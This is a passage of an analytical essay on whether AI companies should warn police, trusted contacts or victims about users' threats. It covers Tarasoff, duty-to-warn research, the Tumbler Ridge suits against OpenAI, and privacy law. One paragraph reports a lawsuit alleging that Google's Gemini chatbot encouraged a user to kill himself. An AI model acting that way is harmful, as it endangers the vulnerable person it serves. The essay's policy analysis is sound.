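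An alert names the account holder, who may not be the person typing. If a flatmate borrows a laptop and confides in ChatGPT while the owner is logged in, the alert goes to the owner's trusted contact. The owner truthfully tells the contact that they are fine, and nobody checks on the flatmate. Contacts should therefore ask whether anyone else uses the account. If an alert appears on a shared phone or tablet, the whole household can also see information that the user meant for one person.

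Chosen contacts also go out of date as phone numbers change and friendships end. A contact who asks OpenAI's support staff to remove them may wait up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, and any alert sent during that wait still goes to someone who has asked to be removed.

An outdated contact is most dangerous when it is a former partner. Suppose the user in case C nominated him in May and fled in September without thinking about ChatGPT's settings. If she then writes about suicide, the alert tells the man she is hiding from that she is vulnerable and encourages him to get in touch. It doesn't include her address, but it gives him a reason to ask her friends where she is. OpenAI could ask users every few months whether their contact is still the right person. It could also name the contact in the warning that ChatGPT shows before human review,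 and let the user remove or replace them. Some people who need help would remove their contact to stop the alert, but this may be the only chance the user in case C has to keep it from reaching him.

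## The duty to warn in clinical practice and whether it fits AI companies

Long before AI companies did, therapists had to decide what to do when a patient told them in private about a plan to kill an unsuspecting person. Most American states now require the therapist to act. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and relatives of the dead want courts to hold OpenAI to a similar duty.

### The Tarasoff judgments

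In August 1969 an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist wanted him in a mental hospital for observation, and two colleagues agreed. The psychologist told the campus police, first orally and then in a letter to their chief. Officers detained the patient but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then asked for the letter back, ordered the destruction of the psychologist's notes and blocked any further attempt to confine the patient. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. The patient persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and killed her on 27 October.

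The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) takes these facts from her parents' complaint. The judges had to decide only whether the parents could sue if the facts were true. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

The California Supreme Court first ruled on this duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974). It held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient must give that warning. The judges also based the duty on the "bungled" attempt to confine the patient, which may have put him off therapy and made him more dangerous. An AI company that bans an angry user and tells nobody could face a similar argument. But the court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this opinion with one that relies on the relationship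 between therapist and patient.

The 1976 duty requires a therapist to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, the therapist may have to warn the victim, tell someone likely to pass the warning on, notify the police, or take some other step. The duty begins when the therapist concludes, or a competent member of the profession would have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence.

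The court let the parents sue even though the therapists had already told the police. The therapists knew that the patient was free again and dangerous, but they hadn't warned Tarasoff or anyone likely to tell her. If the same rule applied to an AI company, a referral in case B might not be enough unless somebody also warned Daniel. The campus police had held the patient in custody, but they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because the court found they had no special relationship with him or her.

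Two of the judges who disagreed with the majority made arguments that apply well to AI companies. Justice Mosk would have imposed the duty only on a therapist who actually predicted violence. He argued that psychiatrists forecast violence so badly that judging them on what they should have predicted would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice Clark opposed the duty altogether. He thought frightened therapists would warn about or lock up many harmless patients, and cited an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would become violent. The majority accepted that forecasts are often wrong but thought unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

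### What a plaintiff has to show

The law ordinarily doesn't require anyone to control another adult or warn people about him. Someone who sees a stranger buy a gun and mutter about his wife can legally walk away. Tarasoff created an exception based on a therapist's special relationship with a patient, and later law has mostly also required a serious threat and a victim the therapist can identify.

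*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) shows how harsh the last requirement can be. A county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he hadn't threatened any particular child. A user who names Daniel would meet this requirement, but one who describes shooting people in a school, without naming the school, might not.

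California's legislature narrowed the duty further in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist is not liable merely because they should have seen the danger, which is close to what Mosk wanted. According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), the legislature clarified in 2013 that the duty is solely to protect. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police gets immunity. One who thinks a warning would provoke the patient can take other steps instead, and is liable only if those steps were negligent.

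The option to take other steps matters in a case like Daniel's. If he and the user live in the same building, a phone call from a stranger might lead him to go upstairs and confront the user. A therapist can weigh that risk after weeks of conversation with the patient, but a company's reviewer would mostly be guessing.

### Where therapists must warn, may warn or have no rule

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to and four with no rule. *The Tarasoff Rule* counts 34 states that require it, 23 by statute and 11 through their courts. The totals differ partly because some researchers include states whose courts have only hinted that they would impose the duty.

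In Texas, a therapist may warn but doesn't have to. A psychiatrist there knew that a patient felt like killing his stepfather but told neither the family nor the police, and the patient later killed the stepfather. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court refused to let the widow sue. The state's confidentiality statute allowed the psychiatrist to tell the police but didn't require it. A therapist who gives no warning could therefore be liable for damages in one state but not in another, and ChatGPT has users in every state.

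The leading Canadian case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), comes from British Columbia. A man facing trial for assaulting a prostitute told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill other prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada decided that the psychiatrist could disclose this, even though legal privilege strongly protected the conversation. Disclosure required a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence. The women of one district counted as a group. A threat could count as imminent even if someone vowed to carry it out three years later, provided it was clear and convincing enough. This is a better definition of imminence than the one OpenAI's published standard suggests. But the court decided only that the psychiatrist could disclose the threat, not whether he had to, so Canadian plaintiffs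 have no equivalent of *Tarasoff* from the country's highest court.

### Confidentiality as a safety measure

Clark's main objection was that the duty would make people less safe. Without a promise of secrecy, he argued, some violent people would never see a therapist, others would hide their worst thoughts, and those who did confess would stop trusting the therapist who reported them. In his view, all of them would miss treatment that might have prevented an attack. The majority replied that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but that therapists should disclose only when necessary to avert danger, and then discreetly.

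The US Supreme Court later relied on similar reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), when it protected therapists' records from use in court. According to *Defining the Legal Boundaries of Psychiatric Confidentiality*, the court recognised that patients need an assurance of privacy before they will talk about painful things.

*Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* offers some direct evidence that people hold back. Young adults in the study described hiding suicidal thoughts from professionals because they feared police involvement or being put in a locked ward. One student who had moved to another state for university wasn't honest with a counsellor because they didn't know the reporting laws there. Part of the damage in that case came from uncertainty, which a clear published rule could reduce. The study concerns suicide, though, and someone planning to shoot Daniel may have other reasons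 to keep quiet.

### Did duty-to-warn laws increase homicide?

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction on national data. The abstract of the published version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), reports that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised a state's homicide rate by about 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. An earlier version, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), describes the method in detail.

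He classified each state's law as mandatory, discretionary or absent for every year from 1981 to 2003, and took homicide rates from death certificates. Because states adopted their laws in different years, he could compare each state before and after adoption while accounting for national changes in homicide and the state's own trend. He also controlled for unemployment, drugs, alcohol taxes, police spending and suicide rates, among other factors. Discretionary laws, which permit a warning but don't require it, had no statistically clear effect.

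Several of his checks support the result. Tarasoff covers people whom the patient knows or can identify, so excluding killings by strangers should strengthen the effect, and it did, by around seven percentage points. Mandatory laws didn't predict manslaughter, which isn't planned and so wouldn't be disclosed to a therapist beforehand. Of 30 estimates for car theft, larceny and robbery, three were significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance.

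The first reason to doubt the effect is its size. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share were the same, this group's killings would have to rise by half to raise total homicides by 5%. He notes that the laws could also affect people who avoid treatment. Even if including them doubled the group's share to 20%, its killings would still have to rise by a quarter, which is a lot to attribute to a rule that most patients never encounter.

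Edwards also didn't observe any patients. He suggests that patients conceal violent thoughts or avoid therapy, or that therapists turn risky people away, but leaves open which happens. The surveys he cites are weak support because therapists had a professional interest in getting rid of the duty. In one, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and in another, 60% did.

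The timing of the laws may also bias Edwards's estimates. Most states adopted them while crack cocaine was driving homicide up and then down at different speeds in different cities, and his measures of the drug are rough. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that this kind of model can mislead when places adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time, because early adopters serve as comparisons for later ones. Edwards's estimates tended to grow after a law's first two years, though the increase was not statistically significant.

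The study is a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives, but it is not strong evidence that the duty leads to more deaths. It also has limited relevance to AI companies, because people who avoid a therapist lose treatment, whereas ChatGPT may or may not have helped the people who avoid it.

### How well the analogy holds

The duty in Tarasoff grew out of the relationship between a therapist and a patient. A therapist agrees to treat each patient, while an AI company accepts almost anyone with an email address. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a social website owed no duty of care to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he met there. OpenAI could argue that it too only runs a website. But that site carried messages between people, whereas ChatGPT writes its own replies. If ChatGPT has discussed a user's anger at a particular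 person for two months, it is hard to describe the company as a bystander. Whether the company's relationship with the user creates a duty is probably the most open legal question here, and courts could decide it either way.

The court measured therapists against the skill and care of their profession. Reviewers at AI companies have no licence, shared training or body of accepted practice, so a jury would have little to measure them against except each company's own rules, which would reward companies for keeping those rules vague. Even qualified people find this area difficult. Pabian, Welfel and Beebe (2009) surveyed psychologists about their state's duty to protect, and about three-quarters chose the wrong description of it.

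The decisions in the two cases were made in similar ways. In Berkeley, a psychologist thought the patient was dangerous and his superior overruled him. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) relays newspaper reports that roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the attacker's account before the company's leaders overruled those who wanted to call the police. Edelson is a law firm that sues OpenAI, and it uses the page to look for clients. Under Mosk's rule, a court would have to decide whose prediction counts. If only the final decision counts, a company could avoid liability by leaving that decision to a manager who tends to be optimistic about the risk.

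A therapist also has options between staying silent and calling the police. They can ask the patient about guns, schedule another session within days, involve the family or arrange a hospital admission. A reviewer at an AI company can read the conversation, ban the user and report them. Therapists who do call the police can explain who the patient is and what has provoked him before. Even then, *Florida Law Enforcement Policies for and Experience With Tarasoff-Like Reporting* cautions against assuming that local officers are prepared for such warnings. The company's one advantage is an exact record of what the user wrote, while a therapist relies on notes and memory.

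Therapists normally know a patient's name and address and can often work out who the victim is. The 1976 opinion doesn't require them to investigate, but they can't ignore an identity that a moment's thought would reveal. For an AI company, the equivalent might be searching the user's earlier chats. If the user mentioned last month that Daniel manages the hardware shop on Station Road, the company could identify him in seconds, but only by searching weeks of private conversation. A duty to identify victims would therefore require companies to read more of their users' private conversations.

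Unnecessary warnings are a bigger problem at the scale of an AI service. The majority in 1976 had in mind a therapist who warns about one patient after several sessions. For an AI company, the same rule would apply to every flagged conversation on a service with more than a billion users, even though a judge looking at one flagged account might see hardly any burden in a phone call. California courts weigh the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community before they impose a new duty, and here both depend on how many calls the rule would produce.

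Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, so a patient who later makes a threat has had fair notice. Few ChatGPT users have read the equivalent policy, which makes a report feel more like a betrayal. The company can fix this by telling users about the policy, and it doesn't need a court to do so.

Clark's argument about secrecy is weaker for chatbots than for therapists, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people would each confide a planned attack if the conversation were secret, but only 40 would if there were a duty to warn. A good therapist talks 30% of those who confide out of attacking, a chatbot talks 5% out of it, and warnings stop half of the rest. Therapists would then prevent 30 attacks with secrecy and 26 with a duty to warn, while chatbots would prevent 5 with secrecy and 21 with a duty to warn.

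| | Attacks averted with secrecy | Attacks averted with a duty to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 30 | 26 (12 by talking, 14 by warnings) |
| Chatbot | 5 | 21 (2 by talking, 19 by warnings) |

A duty to warn reduces people's trust in whoever they confide in. That loss of trust makes the duty harmful in therapy but useful for a chatbot, where there is less treatment to lose. However, the figures leave out everyone who was never going to attack anybody. A chatbot may be the only place where these people talk about frightening thoughts, and a false report could be ruinous for them.

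### A crisis line, a teacher or an email provider?

Cheon and colleagues draw comparisons with counselling, social media and email. Crisis line workers and teachers would be useful additions, because both hear threats without being the speaker's therapist.

| | How the relationship begins | Can they ask questions? | Do they know who the person is? | Legal duty to pass on a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
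| Therapist | Accepts a patient | Yes | Yes | In most American states |
| Crisis line | Answers whoever calls | Yes | Often not | Mostly the line's own policy |
| Teacher | Teaches whoever is in the class | Yes | Yes | Varies; American teachers must report suspected child abuse |
| Email provider | Anyone can open an account | No | Account data | Generally none, though it must report child abuse images it finds |
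| AI company | Anyone can open an account | The model can; a reviewer normally can't | Account data and whatever the user typed | Unsettled |

The teacher is the least helpful comparison because a school sees the pupil every day and has some control over the building. In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. The decision shows that courts will recognize new special relationships. But the court's reasoning depends on students relying on the university for a safe classroom, and Daniel doesn't rely on OpenAI for anything.

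If AI companies are to have a legal duty to warn, it would naturally begin when a reviewer has read a threat and believes it. Until someone reads the conversation, the company resembles an email provider, storing private text for millions of people. Hardly anyone thinks Gmail should be responsible for every threat in an unread message. Once a reviewer has read the threat and believes it, the company is more like a crisis line whose supervisor has overheard a call. The supervisor can't treat the caller but knows that somebody may be about to die.

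### Lior's narrow duty and the replies to it

Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, reaches a similar conclusion. In a shorter article, Lior (2026) proposes a duty to warn that begins only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case, and that could cover the most serious and credible threats first. In the longer one, Lior would let courts work out the details case by case. A company might meet the duty by restricting an account or, in extreme cases, by alerting the authorities or an emergency contact.

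She gives two main reasons. The first is that therapists must break a professional promise of confidentiality to warn anyone, while technology companies have made much weaker promises, so a duty to warn would conflict less with their commitments. The second is that courts could ask what the company knew and what it did, as they have long done in negligence cases, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

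Her first reason, weak confidentiality, removes an objection to the duty but doesn't create one. In Tarasoff, the duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient. A postal worker who reads a threatening postcard has made no promise of secrecy to the sender, but that alone doesn't oblige them to find the victim. Her second reason is stronger, particularly for a case like Tumbler Ridge, in which the company had looked at the account and made a decision.

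Lior recognises that a broad duty, like compulsory reporting, could tempt companies to stop monitoring, but she expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. Her narrow version has the same problem, because if the duty begins only with human review, the company safest from lawsuits is one that employs no reviewers. If courts punish that company for failing to look, the duty becomes one to search everyone's conversations, which is the surveillance she wants to avoid. A legislature could prevent this by setting a minimum level of monitoring separately and limiting liability for failing to warn to cases that somebody has read.

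The duty could also lead companies to report too much, as heavy fines lead banks to do, because a bereaved family has a strong reason to sue, while a user whom the police visited over a joke has little chance of winning damages. Clark predicted that therapists would do the same, though they at least risk losing the patient. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI told a newspaper that reporting people too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. A legal department facing 37 claims would give that concern less weight.

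A workable duty to warn for AI companies would combine Mosk's rule with California's statute. A company would have to act once its reviewer concluded that a user had seriously threatened an identifiable person. It would be immune from liability if it made reasonable efforts to tell the police and, where it safely could, the person in danger. It wouldn't be liable for failing to predict violence from a conversation that its staff had honestly judged harmless. Tumbler Ridge would remain a hard case, because the reviewers disagreed and the public doesn't know whether the attacker identified a school.

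### The cases now in court

The phrase "failure to warn" has two meanings in these lawsuits, and a single complaint can allege both. In product liability, it means failing to tell customers that a product is dangerous, such as by selling a ladder without stating its weight limit. In the Tarasoff sense, it means failing to tell a potential victim or the police about a dangerous person.

The Tumbler Ridge suits concern the second meaning. Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that seven families of victims sued first, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and 30 more plaintiffs followed in September. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims in total against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The new plaintiffs, who are teachers, students and a principal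 who were at the school, allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). This conflicts with OpenAI's account of its June 2025 decision, and no court has yet decided which is right.

British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities about the attacker's chats, as Moon reported on 22 September (*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In early September, the province's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. He promised that the province would join the litigation if that didn't hinder the families (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

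Lior discusses a case against Google that mixes the two meanings. In March 2026 a father sued over his son's death, alleging that the Gemini chatbot had encouraged the son to kill himself so that he and the chatbot could be together. The legal claims are product liability and negligence, but the complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Lior thinks this might support a duty to protect the user. Under her own narrow test, though, it would matter whether a person had reviewed those flags, and the number of automated flags doesn't show that.

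The lawsuit most like Tarasoff may be the California case alleging that OpenAI failed to warn a stalker's targets. If the plaintiff can prove that staff had reviewed the targets' names, the case would involve identifiable victims and a human reader, and the court would have to address directly whether a special relationship existed.

Plaintiffs in all these cases must also prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide the negligence claims. It also says courts are unlikely to apply strict product liability to software, which they have usually treated as a service. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented the attack the following February. OpenAI could point to Tarasoff, where the police received a warning, detained the man and let him go.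 The families could answer that Canadian police might have found and removed guns, which the Berkeley officers had no reason to do.

OpenAI wants the California court to dismiss the cases before considering these questions. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions in mid-September. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports its argument that any legal action belongs in British Columbia. The argument is serious because the attack, the victims and most of the witnesses were there, but OpenAI decided not to call the police, and it is based in San Francisco. Moving the cases would take them out of the state where the duty to protect originated. It could also reduce the families' compensation, because British Columbia's wrongful death law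 has traditionally compensated relatives mainly for lost income and support, and most of the people killed at the school were children.

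## What privacy and disclosure law allows, requires and forbids

A court can hardly blame OpenAI for not warning anyone about a dangerous user unless the law allowed it to. Privacy statutes restrict whom a company may tell about a conversation and how long it may keep the record. Legislators wrote most of these statutes with email, hospitals or social media in mind, so they fit chatbots poorly. They often treat case A more strictly than case B.

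### May the company hand over the conversation unasked?

The main American statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, prohibits email providers, cloud storage companies and similar services from disclosing the contents of users' communications. One exception, section 2702(b)(8), allows a provider to disclose contents to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. Section 2702(c)(4) applies the same test to account records, such as a billing address or an IP address.

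"Any person" includes the user, so OpenAI could lawfully call emergency services in case A, but it chooses not to refer suicide risk to the police. The danger doesn't have to be immediate, because Congress removed that word from the exception for contents in 2002. A company could report a user who is buying guns for an attack months away, as long as it honestly believes that the police need to know now. A threat to an empty building wouldn't qualify, although Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. A separate exception covers the provider's own rights and property. Cheon and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark because it protects the provider and not people.

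The limit on who may receive the information matters more. The emergency exception allows disclosure only to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. "Contents" includes the meaning of a message as well as its words, so if OpenAI phoned Daniel to say that a user had threatened to shoot him, it would be disclosing contents to a private person. It would have to tell the police instead and ask them to warn him. A court that imposed a Tarasoff-style duty to warn the victim directly would therefore be requiring a warning that a federal statute seems to forbid.

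In case A, the same limit applies to the user's sister. But OpenAI can alert her because another exception covers disclosures made with the user's consent, which the user gives in advance through Trusted Contact.

Foreign police aren't governmental entities under the Act. A company can give them account records, but in an emergency it is safer to send the conversation itself through an American agency. The reports about the Brazilian farmer and the South Korean bomb threat both went to the FBI first. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada don't remove this restriction.

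### Does the Act cover chatbots?

No court appears to have settled whether the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots. The Act covers services that let people send and receive communications, and services that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers both a user's prompts and the model's replies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text typed into online forms as the contents of communications.

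Federal investigators seem to agree, since they cited the Act in 2025 when they applied for a warrant for ChatGPT data. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

The main argument against coverage is that 18 U.S.C. § 2702 protects data held by a storage or processing service only if the provider isn't authorized to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. OpenAI trains models on consumers' chats by default, and its staff read some chats for safety. In July 2024, a California appeal court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, which use their customers' content for their own business. An article in Lawfare argued that the ruling "eviscerates" the Act's protections. California's supreme court agreed to review the case, so the appeal court's reasoning is far from settled law.

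If that argument succeeds, the Act would no longer stop a company from warning Daniel. But it would also no longer stop the company from selling the conversation or giving it to the user's employer, and only the company's promises and other laws could prevent this. A company would also have fewer duties the more it used people's chats. Pfefferkorn's reading avoids that result and is probably the better one. A careful company should assume that the Act applies, because if it is wrong, it will only have routed some warnings through the police unnecessarily.

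### Health privacy law in the United States

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, is more permissive. Under 45 CFR 164.512(j), a hospital or therapist may disclose a patient's information if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. They may tell anyone reasonably able to help, including the target of the threat, so a therapist could phone Daniel.

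OpenAI can't rely on this rule for ordinary ChatGPT users, because HIPAA doesn't cover most chatbot companies. HIPAA would apply if a hospital hired OpenAI to run a chatbot for its patients. It can therefore protect a message about suicide in a hospital's app but not the same message in ChatGPT, even if the same model writes both replies.

### Canada's rule and Bill C-36

PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, lets a company disclose personal information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must tell them about the disclosure in writing without delay. A company may also, on its own initiative, disclose information without consent to a government institution if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to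 a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

Canadian law therefore allows a direct warning to Daniel. The company could report case B to the police under the crime exception, which doesn't require notice to the user. Case A involves no crime, so the company would have to use the emergency exception and write to the user afterwards. That notice is fair to someone who wakes up in hospital and wonders who called the ambulance. In case C the notice could reach the violent partner, and the emergency exception has no provision for that risk.

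The Canadian government proposed a replacement for the law in June 2026. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), it is the third attempt in six years, after two earlier bills died. Clauses 31 and 44 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) keep the two exceptions almost unchanged. The crime exception applies however minor the crime, so it would let a company report a user who confessed to shoplifting. Parliament could limit reports from private AI conversations to threats to life.

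### Must it tell the police?

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to report case B. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime involving a "threat to the life or safety of a person or persons" has happened or is likely to happen. It must also hand over all relevant information it has. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's published standard, because a suspicion is enough and the danger needn't be imminent.

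The duty applies only to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one. They cite other scholars who object that the model produces the text and the user merely asks for it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the replies, but point out that users write the prompts. Users also expect to find old conversations and continue them, which amounts to an implied request to store them. The case is stronger for custom versions of ChatGPT, because the people who build them upload instructions and files for others to use.

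The argument is convincing for ordinary chats but weaker for temporary ones. A user who opens a temporary chat has asked OpenAI not to keep the conversation in their history, and the company stores it for up to 30 days for its own reasons. If courts accept that distinction, Article 18 might cover a threat in an ordinary chat but not the same threat in a temporary one.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service". By January 2027, OpenAI must meet extra duties, such as assessing the service's systemic risks, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The designation doesn't settle whether Article 18 applies, because the Act doesn't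 specify whether a search engine is a hosting service, though Lorente and Gardhouse think it is.

Article 18 wouldn't normally require a report in case A, since suicide isn't generally a crime in the EU. In case C, the user describes her partner's assaults, which gives the company grounds to suspect a crime against her safety. If a reviewer reads the conversation, the company may have to tell the police even though she hasn't decided to. It should then describe the violence but leave out her new address, which isn't relevant to a past assault and could end up in a file that the partner's lawyer can read.

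US federal law requires online providers that know of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse (18 U.S.C. § 2258A), but it has no equivalent requirement for threats of violence. The existing duty works fairly well because an illegal image is usually illegal wherever it appears, but Cheon and colleagues cite a study that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police. A similar duty for threats would probably produce worse reports, because reviewers would have to judge intent as well as content.

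State courts may still create a duty through negligence law. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), expects more lawsuits over when companies must report to the police. She also thinks it is unclear whether chatbots get the legal immunity that American law gives websites for what their users post.

PIPEDA doesn't require companies to report threats, and Bill C-36 wouldn't change that. A companion bill, C-34, deals with chatbot safety. In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who advises the Canadian government, warns that any legal threshold for reporting would have to be very narrow. A Conservative member of parliament has proposed that a judge, rather than a government body, should decide when anyone may access users'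 personal information. Requiring a judge's decision is a good safeguard for investigations, but it is too slow when a user says he has a gun and is waiting outside a shop.

Children are a partial exception. In British Columbia, anyone with reason to believe that a child needs protection must report it, and some American states have similar rules. A reviewer who reads that a 14-year-old lives with an abusive father may be legally required to tell a child protection agency, although it is unclear how far the provincial law applies to a reviewer in San Francisco.

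### May the company collect and keep the detail?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every step from storing the message to telling the police. A company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. Article 9 adds a stricter rule for sensitive categories such as health data, which includes statements about suicidal thoughts. The address in case A is ordinary personal data by itself, but the company's log links it to the statement about suicide.

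Explicit consent is the obvious Article 9 exception for a chatbot. Freely typing a message is not explicit consent for OpenAI to store it, score it for risk and show it to a reviewer. The text beside a sign-up tick box would have to describe those uses clearly, and consent obtained during a crisis would be easier to challenge.

Article 9 also allows a company to use health data to protect someone's vital interests, which roughly means their life, but only if the person the data is about is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. While the user in case A is still answering questions, they can presumably consent, so the exception doesn't apply. If they write that they have taken an overdose and then stop replying, the company can use the data without consent, but by then an ambulance may be too late.

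Some people in a suicidal crisis are incapable of consent, but a reviewer can't tell who they are from a few messages, and treating everyone who mentions suicide as incapable would take the decision away from many people who can make it. A clear statutory exception would be better, like the one in British law that in some circumstances allows organisations to use health data without consent to protect people at risk of harm.

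Facebook's experience suggests this is a practical problem. The company left the EU out when it introduced its suicide-detection system in 2017. In 2020 Instagram began using similar software there to hide harmful posts automatically but, unlike elsewhere, it didn't send them to human reviewers or contact emergency services. Instagram said it was still discussing this with its Irish regulator.

The GDPR is easier to satisfy in case B. A threat to shoot Daniel isn't health data, so Article 9 doesn't usually apply. Under Article 6, a company may use ordinary personal data to protect another person's life, whether or not the user could consent. If Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies, the company can also rely on its legal duty to report. It should still leave the user's diagnosis, which is health data, out of the referral unless the police need it.

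Daniel also has rights, because the company holds information about him. Article 14 normally requires a company that gets people's data from somebody else to inform them within a month at most. It makes exceptions where giving notice would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose of holding the data. OpenAI can't write to everyone its users mention, and most people wouldn't want it to. But once a reviewer believes that Daniel is in danger, the company can no longer claim that finding him would take disproportionate effort, and telling him serves the purpose for which it kept his name.

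Data minimisation, another GDPR principle, means collecting and keeping only what a purpose requires. In case A, the street address serves a safety purpose only until the danger has passed. In case C, keeping the address in the log serves no safety purpose unless she asks for help. The GDPR gives that address no special status, even though it is the most dangerous detail of the three, so its protection depends on the company's general duty to protect data according to the risk.

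A user who has recovered can ask the company to erase the conversation. The company must normally answer within a month, but it may keep what it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty. The request should also cover the risk score and any safety summary, because these are personal data about the user. If the conversation was fiction, the user can ask the company to correct the record, but only if they know it was flagged.

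The United States has no comparable federal law for consumer health data held by chatbot companies. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, partly fills the gap by covering information that reveals a consumer's physical or mental health. A company needs consent to collect such information for anything beyond what the requested service requires, and separate consent to share it. Users can demand deletion, including from backups, and can sue. The Act has an exception for preventing and reporting illegal activity, which would cover case B, but it doesn't appear to have a general one for medical emergencies. As in the EU, reporting a threat is easier to justify legally than calling the user's sister without being asked.

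Canada's current law relies on consent and lets companies keep personal information only as long as they need it. Bill C-36 would let them collect and use it without consent when this is necessary for a product's safety and a reasonable person would expect it. Scanning for suicidal users might pass that test if people knew about it, so companies have a good reason to publicise the practice. According to Blaney McMurtry (2026), a company asked to delete someone's information would also have to make sure that its service providers deleted it.

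### Can the state obtain it?

American police usually use a warrant to request a conversation from a company, but sometimes they read it on the user's phone instead. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Chats often appear in criminal cases because the phone's owner let officers look through it. A user who calls the police for help in case C may hand over their phone to show the partner's threats, without thinking about the chats on it.

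OpenAI requires a warrant before disclosing user content, while Pfefferkorn describes xAI's policy as more ambiguous because it also mentions subpoenas and court orders. If the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover chatbots, a user's protection against a subpoena would depend on the Constitution.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search usually requires a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether the doctrine applies to chat histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*.

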